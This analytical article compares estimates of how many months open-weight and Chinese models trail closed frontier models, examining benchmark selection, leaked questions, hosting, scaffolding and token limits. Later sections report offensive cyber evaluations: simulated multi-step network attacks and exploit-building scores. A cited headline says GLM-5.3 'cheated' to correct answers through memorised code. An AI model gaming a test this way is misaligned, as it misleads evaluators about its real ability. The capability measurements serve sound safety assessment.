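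With CAISI's domain weights, the average difference in the table is 20 percentage points, and these three benchmarks contribute almost 18 of them. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the average difference would be 14 points. This is only a rough check, since CAISI's calculation uses odds and covers more benchmarks, but it shows that the result depends heavily on giving abstract reasoning, which has one benchmark, the same weight as mathematics, which has three. The mathematics tests were by then too easy to separate the best models, so giving them more weight would have reduced the measured lag without showing that the models were closer in ability.

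The cyber result also has a weakness, because CAISI tested V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set. That estimate is the only cyber result for V4 Pro in the table.

A single ability score doesn't show how two models' relative performance varies by task. V4 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A user who cared mainly about mathematics would rank the two models differently from CAISI.

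GPT-5.5's overall odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4 Pro's, yet the largest ratio that can be worked out from the table, for the hacking challenges, is about 5. (GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on OTIS-AIME-2025, so its odds there have no finite value.) This can happen because averaging over easy and hard tasks can turn a large difference in ability, as IRT defines it, into a modest difference in percentages. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and V4 Pro solves 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would solve 99.6% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall. Its odds on the benchmark as a whole would be only 2.3 times V4 Pro's.

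### DeepSeek's own tests and the criticism of CAISI

DeepSeek's technical report makes V4 Pro look much closer to the leading closed models. CAISI found that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, the same model was eight months behind.

DeepSeek and CAISI reached different results mainly because they included different tests, and a developer has an interest in showing the tests on which its model does well. DeepSeek need not have misreported anything. CAISI confirmed the one result it tried to reproduce, and V4 Pro was close to the American models on several public benchmarks.

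A government body might have the opposite interest, and CAISI anticipated the objection. It said that it had committed to its suite in advance and had not selected benchmarks based on results. But a suite fixed in advance can still favour skills in which American models are strong. CAISI's report also doesn't point to a dated public plan that would let outsiders verify the commitment, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench.

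The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but offers no evidence that politics influenced the tests. Its more substantial criticism is that CAISI's chart shows American models pulling further ahead, whereas Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models.

The scales may explain part of that contrast. On CAISI's scale, a rise from 90% to 99% on a task is as large as a rise from 50% to 92%, because both multiply the odds by about 11. In an average of percentages, the first rise adds 9 points and the second adds 42. The same test results could therefore show a widening gap on one chart and a steady one on the other. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the gap is widening, but a weaker reason to doubt the eight-month estimate for V4 Pro.

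In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future". The fullest description since then appears to be a one-page appendix to CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It adds that the trend lines start with o1, the point when frontier models began to support reasoning, and that a model counts as a frontier model if it beats every earlier model from its own country. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) referred readers to earlier reports for the method.

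In its July assessment, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is shorter than the eight months CAISI had found for V4 Pro, but CAISI had also changed the tests. Its 15 benchmarks no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the three on which V4 Pro had been furthest behind.

### Shorter lags on the Artificial Analysis index

yaroslavvb found much shorter lags for both models on the Artificial Analysis index. V4 Pro's lag was 2.2 months, counted from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

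These low figures are compatible with a large score gap. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. As yaroslavvb points out, we can't tell from a match with GPT-5.4 how far closed models have advanced since.

The Artificial Analysis index sometimes gives the longer lag. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, accounts for the peak of 9.8 months in yaroslavvb's series. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, the first closed models with a higher score are o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, which puts DeepSeek V3 only three and a half months behind. The version of the index that yaroslavvb used relies on the hard benchmarks of 2026, on which older models get low scores, so small errors can change which old closed model counts as the match and therefore how long the lag is.

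According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That 47 is not comparable with GLM-5.2's 51 in June, because Artificial Analysis changed the index's benchmarks between the two dates.

### Benchmarks, matching rule or population

The table compares the estimates for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI did not publish the seven-month figure or the lag for Kimi K2.6 counted from GPT-5; both are conversions of its data.

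| Scores from | Open-weight model | Counting rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May | A statistical tie is a match | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May | Open-weight score must be higher | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May | 8-point gap at 14 points a year | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Kimi K2.6 at release | From the release of GPT-5 | 8.4 months |
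| CAISI | V4 Pro at release | Trend lines, and a model of similar ability | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, using Artificial Analysis | V4 Pro at release | First closed model at or above the score | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's selection, as CAISI reads it | V4 Pro at release | Models of similar ability | 2 months |

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones, but this explains little of the difference between the two estimates in 2026. The most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, V4 Pro, had open weights, and the leading American models were closed. Similarly, in Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly more than the 150.2 of Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, a closed Chinese model released the same day.

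Whether an estimate covered Chinese models or all open-weight models mattered more in earlier years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, more than twice its October estimate for open-weight models. Meta's Llama models shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one, although the two estimates also used different rules for ties.

The matching rule explains much more of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates. Requiring a higher score adds two months to Epoch AI's figure, and using a trend line adds about three. Epoch AI also averages the lag over every day, while CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 applies to a new release. That difference alone would make Epoch AI's lag longer than CAISI's, so it can't explain why Epoch AI's is shorter.

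It is harder to say how much the choice of benchmarks contributed to the difference between Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates. Epoch AI's May table lists V4 Pro without an ECI score, so the two results for that model can't be compared. The nearest substitute is Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier and scores just above GPT-5 on the ECI, close to where CAISI placed V4 Pro. If the two Chinese models were about equally good, the choice of benchmarks explains little of the difference between the two estimates.

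For V4 Pro, the choice of benchmarks made a very large difference. The last three rows of the table use broadly similar counting rules for one model on one date, yet they show gaps of eight months and about two months. Most of that six-month difference comes from the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. Near-ties and counting conventions can't account for a difference that large.

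## How the choice of benchmark changes the lag

Two of the three benchmarks that contributed most to V4 Pro's measured eight-month lag had questions that DeepSeek could not have looked up. Håvard Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, and his colleagues found a similar pattern across many models in *How far behind are open models?* (listed on the post-ranking site Backlist on 28 May 2026). Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

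The lag measured on private tests is closer to the truth than the lag measured on public ones if open developers train their models for public tests, but it is too high if the people running private tests use faulty servers for open-weight models. There is some evidence for both problems.

### How the 17-benchmark study measures a gap

The team set thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, usually at every 5% from 5% upwards. The gap at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and was the first model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models set the gap at several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counts that gap only once. The study has about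 110 gaps in total, or six to seven per benchmark.

This method tends to give longer figures than the time lag defined at the start, which is based only on the score the open-weight model reaches. In the invented series, model Q scored 118 and the best earlier open-weight model scored 108. With thresholds at 110 and 115, Q closes a nine-month gap that B opened in May and a five-month gap that C opened in September. The time lag on the day Q closes them is five months.

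According to a reply to a reader's question about the study, Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier on ARC-AGI-2, but one of the gaps it closed had been open for about ten months. The study's figure of 8 to 10 months therefore should not be compared directly with Epoch AI's four months. The study's comparison of private and public tests is fairer because it applies the same rule to both.

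The team dates each gap by the release of the open-weight model that closed it. It leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has reached yet, but because it does this for every period, the figures for 2026 are comparable with those for 2024. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Private and public tests show essentially the same trend although they share no benchmarks. The team regards this agreement as suggestive but not as proof. The 110 gaps are not fully independent, because one strong release such as R1 closes gaps on many benchmarks at once.

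Many benchmarks lack results for some important models. The measured lag is too long if the missing model is the open-weight one that would have reached a threshold first, and too short if it is the first closed one. For each threshold, the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed the result, and reject the data point if so. The researchers sometimes overruled Claude, but only to accept data points it had rejected. They published Claude's reasons with the data and code, so readers could redo the selection.

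The quality of the scores also varies. According to the team's own audit, a single independent tester ran every model in a comparable way on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private. Another four rely largely on scores that developers reported or users submitted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard expert questions, the team manually added self-reported scores for every open-weight model that counts as the first to pass a threshold.

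The data also cannot separate the effect of keeping a benchmark private from the effect of its subject matter. Open-weight models trail furthest on reasoning tests, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private. The private set also includes some deliberately unusual or very difficult tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, while the public set includes old and easy ones, such as GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

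### Training for the test

A developer can train a model for a public benchmark without using the benchmark's questions. It can build practice tasks in the same format, score the answers automatically, and reward the model for solving them. The model then improves at that kind of task, but perhaps at little else.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argued that Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which someone can build such an environment. He presumed that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But he thought it naive to explain their results by overfitting alone, since their models also do well on many obscure tests.

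People who use open-weight models often find them weaker than their scores suggest. SemiAnalysis preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, may score higher on SemiAnalysis's composite. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports some brittleness in Kimi K3 despite its exceptionally strong results, though Clark works for Anthropic, a competitor of Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi) reaches a similar view and adds that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. These impressions fit the explanation, but none comes from a controlled comparison.

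Ihle's team speculates that developers also train for the kinds of task that private benchmarks use, though less effectively. If so, the lag on real work is longer than even the private benchmarks indicate.

### Leaked questions

A model may also have been trained on the questions themselves, because public benchmarks circulate online and end up in training data unless the developer filters them out. This can happen to closed models too, so it explains the shorter lag on public benchmarks only if open developers filter less carefully. Ihle's team has no direct evidence that they do.

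The known leaks in the private benchmarks favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation has to send its semi-private questions to outside servers to test a model. Those servers belong to the developer when the model is closed, but usually to a third party with no model of its own to improve when it is open-weight. If a closed developer benefited from this access, its models passed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on private benchmarks is too long.

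Exaggerated scores are a less likely explanation, at least on question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own results on GPQA Diamond with independent runs and found that most agreed closely.

### Faulty hosting

The developer of a closed model has a strong incentive to set up its servers properly. People who test an open-weight model on private questions often avoid its developer's own service, because sending the questions there could leak them. They instead use a third-party host that promises not to keep the data, and some of these hosts run the model badly.

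Epoch AI tested the same open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts to measure how much the host affects the score. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off early. One ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss-120b should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI also found that hosts handled new models worse than established ones, which matters because testers want results as soon as a model comes out.

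The worst of these scores exaggerate the danger, because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. For its published results, it normally repeats the test until the errors are gone. Smaller losses are harder to notice. If thresholds are five points apart, a host that lowers a model's score by five points can make it miss a threshold it should have passed. The measured lag then grows until a later model passes that threshold.

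Ihle's team, Epoch AI and METR (which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete) all use third-party hosts to run private tests of open-weight models. Ihle's team acknowledges that this may lengthen the lag, especially on private benchmarks, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Weakness on unfamiliar work

Private tests may also show a longer lag because they cover work at which open-weight models really are worse. The best evidence comes from Vals AI, a company that writes private tests with experts and runs every model in the same software. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026) compared Vals AI's results for Kimi K3 with those for the best closed models.

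The lag evidently depends on the subject as well. Kimi K3 scored 71.6% on finding answers in 200-page credit agreements, and Claude Fable 5 scored 71.8%. On legal research, Kimi K3 scored 44% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. Opus 5 ranked first in medical coding and mortgage tax, while Kimi K3 came 18th of 76 models in medical coding and 33rd of 90 in mortgage tax. If hidden questions or bad hosting caused the whole lag on private benchmarks, Kimi K3 should have trailed by more on credit agreements. Gradient is an investment firm with an interest in open-weight companies, but the scores are from Vals AI.

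Gradient also cites a test of factual knowledge on which Kimi K3 got 70% right in software engineering and 38% in law. This is weaker evidence because Gradient gives only an overall score for Fable 5, 61%, and law may be harder for every model.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A researcher could separate most of these causes with two experiments. The first tests the same models on a public benchmark and on new questions that match its format and difficulty. If open-weight models' scores drop more than closed models' scores on the new questions, the open-weight models had probably seen the old ones. The second tests the models on an unfamiliar kind of task. If open-weight models keep their scores on the new questions but fall behind on the unfamiliar task, their developers have trained a narrow skill, and "training for the test" and "real weakness elsewhere" both describe the same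 model.

In the other experiment, the researcher runs the same private test twice, once through a rented host and once on their own machine. The second run is possible because the weights are public, and it doesn't require sending the questions to anyone else. Any difference between the two scores comes from the hosting.

SemiAnalysis did part of this work in August 2026. It ran most of the tests itself, using the software and hardware in use when each open-weight model came out and the settings its developer recommended, but it did not compare private benchmarks with public ones.

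In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, PYMNTS reported. Comparing the same models' scores on the old and new versions would show how much each model had gained from familiar material.

### The lag by kind of task

Open-weight models took from about four months to more than eleven to catch up with o1-preview, depending on the test. In the 17-benchmark study, R1 passed several of the thresholds after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's set of reasoning tests, R1 was 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, after 8.5 months. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had caught up after eleven months.

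WeirdML has 19 problems that require models to study data and write working code. Each run allows five attempts and counts the best, and the researchers typically run each task five times. Open-weight models lagged on this test even before reasoning models arrived. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year late. Ihle is involved in both this comparison and the 17-benchmark study, which includes WeirdML, so the two do not independently confirm a long lag.

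SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about open-weight models, finding that the lag roughly halved from each of its three eras to the next. For the current era, it chose four tests of long tasks in software, research and banking. It reported that Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

Three eras are very few for a trend, and whether the wait halves depends on which model starts the third era. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the four tests. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the wait falls from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

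METR's time horizons would be a natural way to check the lag on long tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR lacks the capacity to test every release. There are very few figures for open-weight models. In the discussion under the 17-benchmark study, a reader pointed to Kimi K2 in November 2025, with a horizon of 58 minutes. That was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was about nine months. METR has since changed its set of tasks, so the old figure can't be compared with those of newer closed models.

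Open-weight models seem to have a harder time catching up on tasks with images. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which models check photos of half-built IKEA furniture against the official manual. The builders made some mistakes on purpose, and a model has to name the step that went wrong and describe the problem. It can enlarge the image and run Python code. The best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra ten months later.

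Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on this test, was about seven months behind closed models, compared with about 4.4 months on Epoch AI's general index, according to *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Two of Kimi K3's main open-weight rivals, V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, don't accept images, so the lag in this area depends on fewer developers, and one release could change it quickly.

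Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* quoted Epoch AI's warning that 60 photos from three pieces of furniture may not represent other physical tasks. The small sample also makes the lag imprecise, because the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 13 points. The best score rose by about five points a month, so that margin equals about two and a half months of progress.

Rankings based on human preference can show no lag. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led a ranking in which people compare web pages built by models, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631 (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). If those points work like chess ratings, people would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some closed models solved close to 90%.

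Preference rankings don't always favour open-weight models, however. The investor Tunguz charted ratings from Chatbot Arena, a voting site also known as LMArena. Closed models led by an enormous margin in 2023, the two sides were close for nearly a year after R1, and closed models pulled ahead again from the start of 2026. These rankings measure what people like in tasks they can judge, such as how a web page looks, but not research-level proofs, which an ordinary voter can't check.

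The table collects the results for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the lags on the two indices, using a preliminary ECI score. It compares China with the United States, but Kimi K3 was the leading Chinese model and its American rivals were closed.

| Test | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Human preference for web pages | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
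| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

The last row is a lower limit because Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Kimi K3 compared better on the tests Moonshot selected than on most of those in the table. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19. Two-thirds of the 35 tested vision or tool use, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them.

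The choice of benchmark also affects the trend. Ihle's team found that the lag had grown since January 2025, while yaroslavvb found that it had shrunk on the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, tool use and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and developers can train models on such tasks with automatic scoring. Partly as a joke, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a straight line through the lag on a single measure and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, by Raschka's count, the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind.

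### How an easy test makes the lag vanish

A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimated that the best models now approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within months, and on very good ones within a year or two.

The ECI formula shows how large the ceiling effect described earlier can be. Suppose the best closed model has a capability of 159, the best open-weight model has a capability of 152, and two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.15. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155, the closed model scores 65% and the open-weight model 39%. On an easier one with a difficulty of 120, they score 99.7% and 99.2%, a difference of about one question in 200, even though the gap in capability is the same.

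Counting a statistical tie as a match would then give a lag of zero. The threshold method largely avoids this error because the easy benchmark has no thresholds left once both models have passed 95%, so the current estimate depends on the remaining harder tests.

### Scaffolding, tokens and money

A test of long tasks measures a model together with its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffolding shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, changing the wording of the instructions on GPQA Diamond made no clear difference to gpt-oss-120b's score.

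These shifts can change which model ranks higher. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models work through a computer's command line, Moonshot reported 88.3% for Kimi K3 using its own software. Vals AI, which uses the same software for every model, measured 80.9% for Kimi K3 and 84.6% for Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 is almost four points ahead of Opus 5 by Moonshot's figure and almost four behind by Vals AI's. Opus 5 also had a fallback for requests it refused. If tasks that used the fallback count as failures, its score drops to 81.3%, practically tied with Vals AI's score for Kimi K3.

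Using the same software for every model makes comparison easier, while letting each developer use its best software comes closer to what customers get. Either method is reasonable, but mixing them in one comparison is misleading. The public part of the 17-benchmark study is exposed to this problem because Terminal-Bench accepts submissions with different scaffolding.

The token limit set for a benchmark also affects the measured lag. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens gets no credit for a half-finished answer, and gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens per question to show its ability on GPQA Diamond. scaling01 judges that Kimi K3 generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same result. If so, a tighter limit would make its lag longer.

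Limiting spending instead of tokens can shorten the measured lag. A model with a low price per token can reason for longer or try more often for the same money, so a cheap open-weight model may be closer to the frontier at ten dollars a task than at a million tokens a task. A lag in months means little for such tests unless the tester states the limit. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, stated that they allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack.

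### Matching the test to the policy question

General indices tend to reach policymakers first. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert expects them always to inform policy, although they compress many weaknesses into one number. A narrower test would be more useful for most decisions.

A government that wants to know when a dangerous capability will be available to anyone needs to test that capability, with good scaffolding and a large token budget. Serious attackers will improve the software around a model and pay for more attempts, so a test under ordinary conditions would overestimate the time remaining. A general index could overestimate or underestimate it, as Kimi K3's results on web pages and mathematics show.

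Tests of whether chip controls are holding back Chinese developers should be private and use unfamiliar tasks, because training for public tests would hide a real difference in ability. Testers should run the open-weight models on their own machines, since poor hosting can lower scores and make the controls appear to be working. They should also include closed Chinese models, which a comparison of open-weight models leaves out.

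For a hospital or ministry considering replacing a closed model, the best test is a sample of its own work at the price it can afford. If that work is easy, a tie on an equally easy test is useful information. A programmer who commented on the 17-benchmark study had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose Qwen3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model. It automated much of the boring work and needed such close supervision that the programmer still understood the code.

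## The lag in cyber capability and the time it leaves defenders

Testers have measured the open-weight lag in hacking more directly than in any other dangerous capability. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models 4 to 7 months older. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, though the headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) doesn't mention cyber.

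### Seventy short tasks

AISI used 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as cryptography. Of these, 18 suit people with technical training but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years in the field, and 8 suit experts with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from 5 February, at all four levels of difficulty. Clark puts that gap at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But Clark, reading the same chart, places V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight and a half months.

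A token limit can distort results like these. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus also found that the best models' figure had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The larger budget was therefore worth about ten months of progress:

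log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months.

That is more than the whole lag in AISI's study. But AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

### A simulated attack from start to finish

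AISI also tested whether models can carry out a long attack without help. The attack takes 32 steps in sequence on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI bases the upper end of its range on this result. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, outside AISI's headline range.

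AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Either failure would stop an attack, but the second might disappear with general training unrelated to hacking. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes a step there might fail at it in a well-protected company's network.

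The evidence that the lag has narrowed comes mainly from the short tasks. On the simulation, GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months, which is within the range AISI measured in 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run of the simulation, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times, which could shorten its lag on any step it sometimes gets right.

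### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. It combined four cyber benchmarks using item response theory, separately from its general index, and concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI found the same match on its short tasks, and the same lag of 4.3 months. The model CAISI matched to GLM-5.2 in general ability was two months older than Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall.

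CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a badly configured outside host could not have affected its score. It also tested the newest closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. CAISI's agreement with AISI is stronger evidence because the two bodies used different tasks and token limits.

GLM-5.2 scored far below the best closed models even though the lag was only four months. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hacking challenges described earlier, it solved 39%, compared with 66% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. The gap was this wide because both closed models, which appeared in April, were much better than those of February.

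The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These tasks make up much of a defender's ordinary work, whereas ExploitBench measures the later step of building an attack.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI said in its July study that it would test Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same basis once its weights were released. The joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July, and updated in August, was narrower. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so they used ExploitBench and the 32-step network. They did not give a lag in months.

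Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome the test counts, while the most capable closed models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. On the network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that these results fit AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag. The results don't contradict that estimate, but confirming it would require knowing when closed models were at Kimi K3's level.

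The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model with a verified success on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them. Closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) traces their progress back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first to succeed, open-weight models took about seven and a half months to do the same.

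In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* (2026) reports the developer's own results. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%, which shows no lag. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind on ExploitBench, where it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78%.

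Memorisation can make scores for finding known flaws unreliable. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on open-source code and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, Help Net Security reported. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so memorisation could make the lag look shorter or longer than it is. GLM-5.3 nevertheless completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

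In a separate estimate that Epoch AI published on 16 October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) rank GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and put it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The index applies a modified version of the general ECI method to cyber benchmarks. The first version, which Epoch AI built to assess Mythos Preview, used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested how well models build attacks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, 2026).

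### Whether the estimates agree

AISI measures the lag from the release of the closed model that the open-weight model has matched. Lee and Barry measure it from when the closed frontier was at the open-weight model's level, which is closer to the definition at the start. Comparing the results requires converting AISI's and CAISI's to Lee and Barry's method.

After Opus 4.6, the next closed model that was clearly better at cyber tasks came out no later than 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 followed 70 days later. A slightly better closed model may have come out before April, so the lag under this rule is between 2.3 and 4.3 months. On the simulated network, Opus 4.6 got further than GLM-5.2, so the count for that test starts on 5 February at the latest.

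| Test | Open-weight model | From release of the matched model | From the first better closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months | 2.3 to 4.3 months |
| CAISI, four benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months | 2.3 to 4.3 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | 4.3 to almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |

Using the same rule for both widens the gap between AISI's short-task result and Epoch AI's. The remaining difference is most likely due to when each count ends. Suppose GLM-5.3 was slightly worse than Mythos Preview but better than every earlier closed model. Its lag would have been about 4.7 months when its weights came out in late August and 6.3 months when Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, even though the models had not changed.

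Counting the six to seven months back from the release of the weights instead would give a date around February. GLM-5.3 would then be only about as capable as AISI and CAISI had found GLM-5.2 to be in June. That is hard to believe, since GLM-5.3 solved three of Irregular's scenarios and GLM-5.2 solved none.

The choice of tests may also explain part of the difference. If open-weight models are particularly weak at building attacks, an index made up mostly of attack-building tests would show a longer lag. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 don't settle whether open-weight models have this weakness. The model trailed Mythos Preview by more on ExploitBench than on the hacking challenges, but it trailed GPT-5.5 by more on the hacking challenges.

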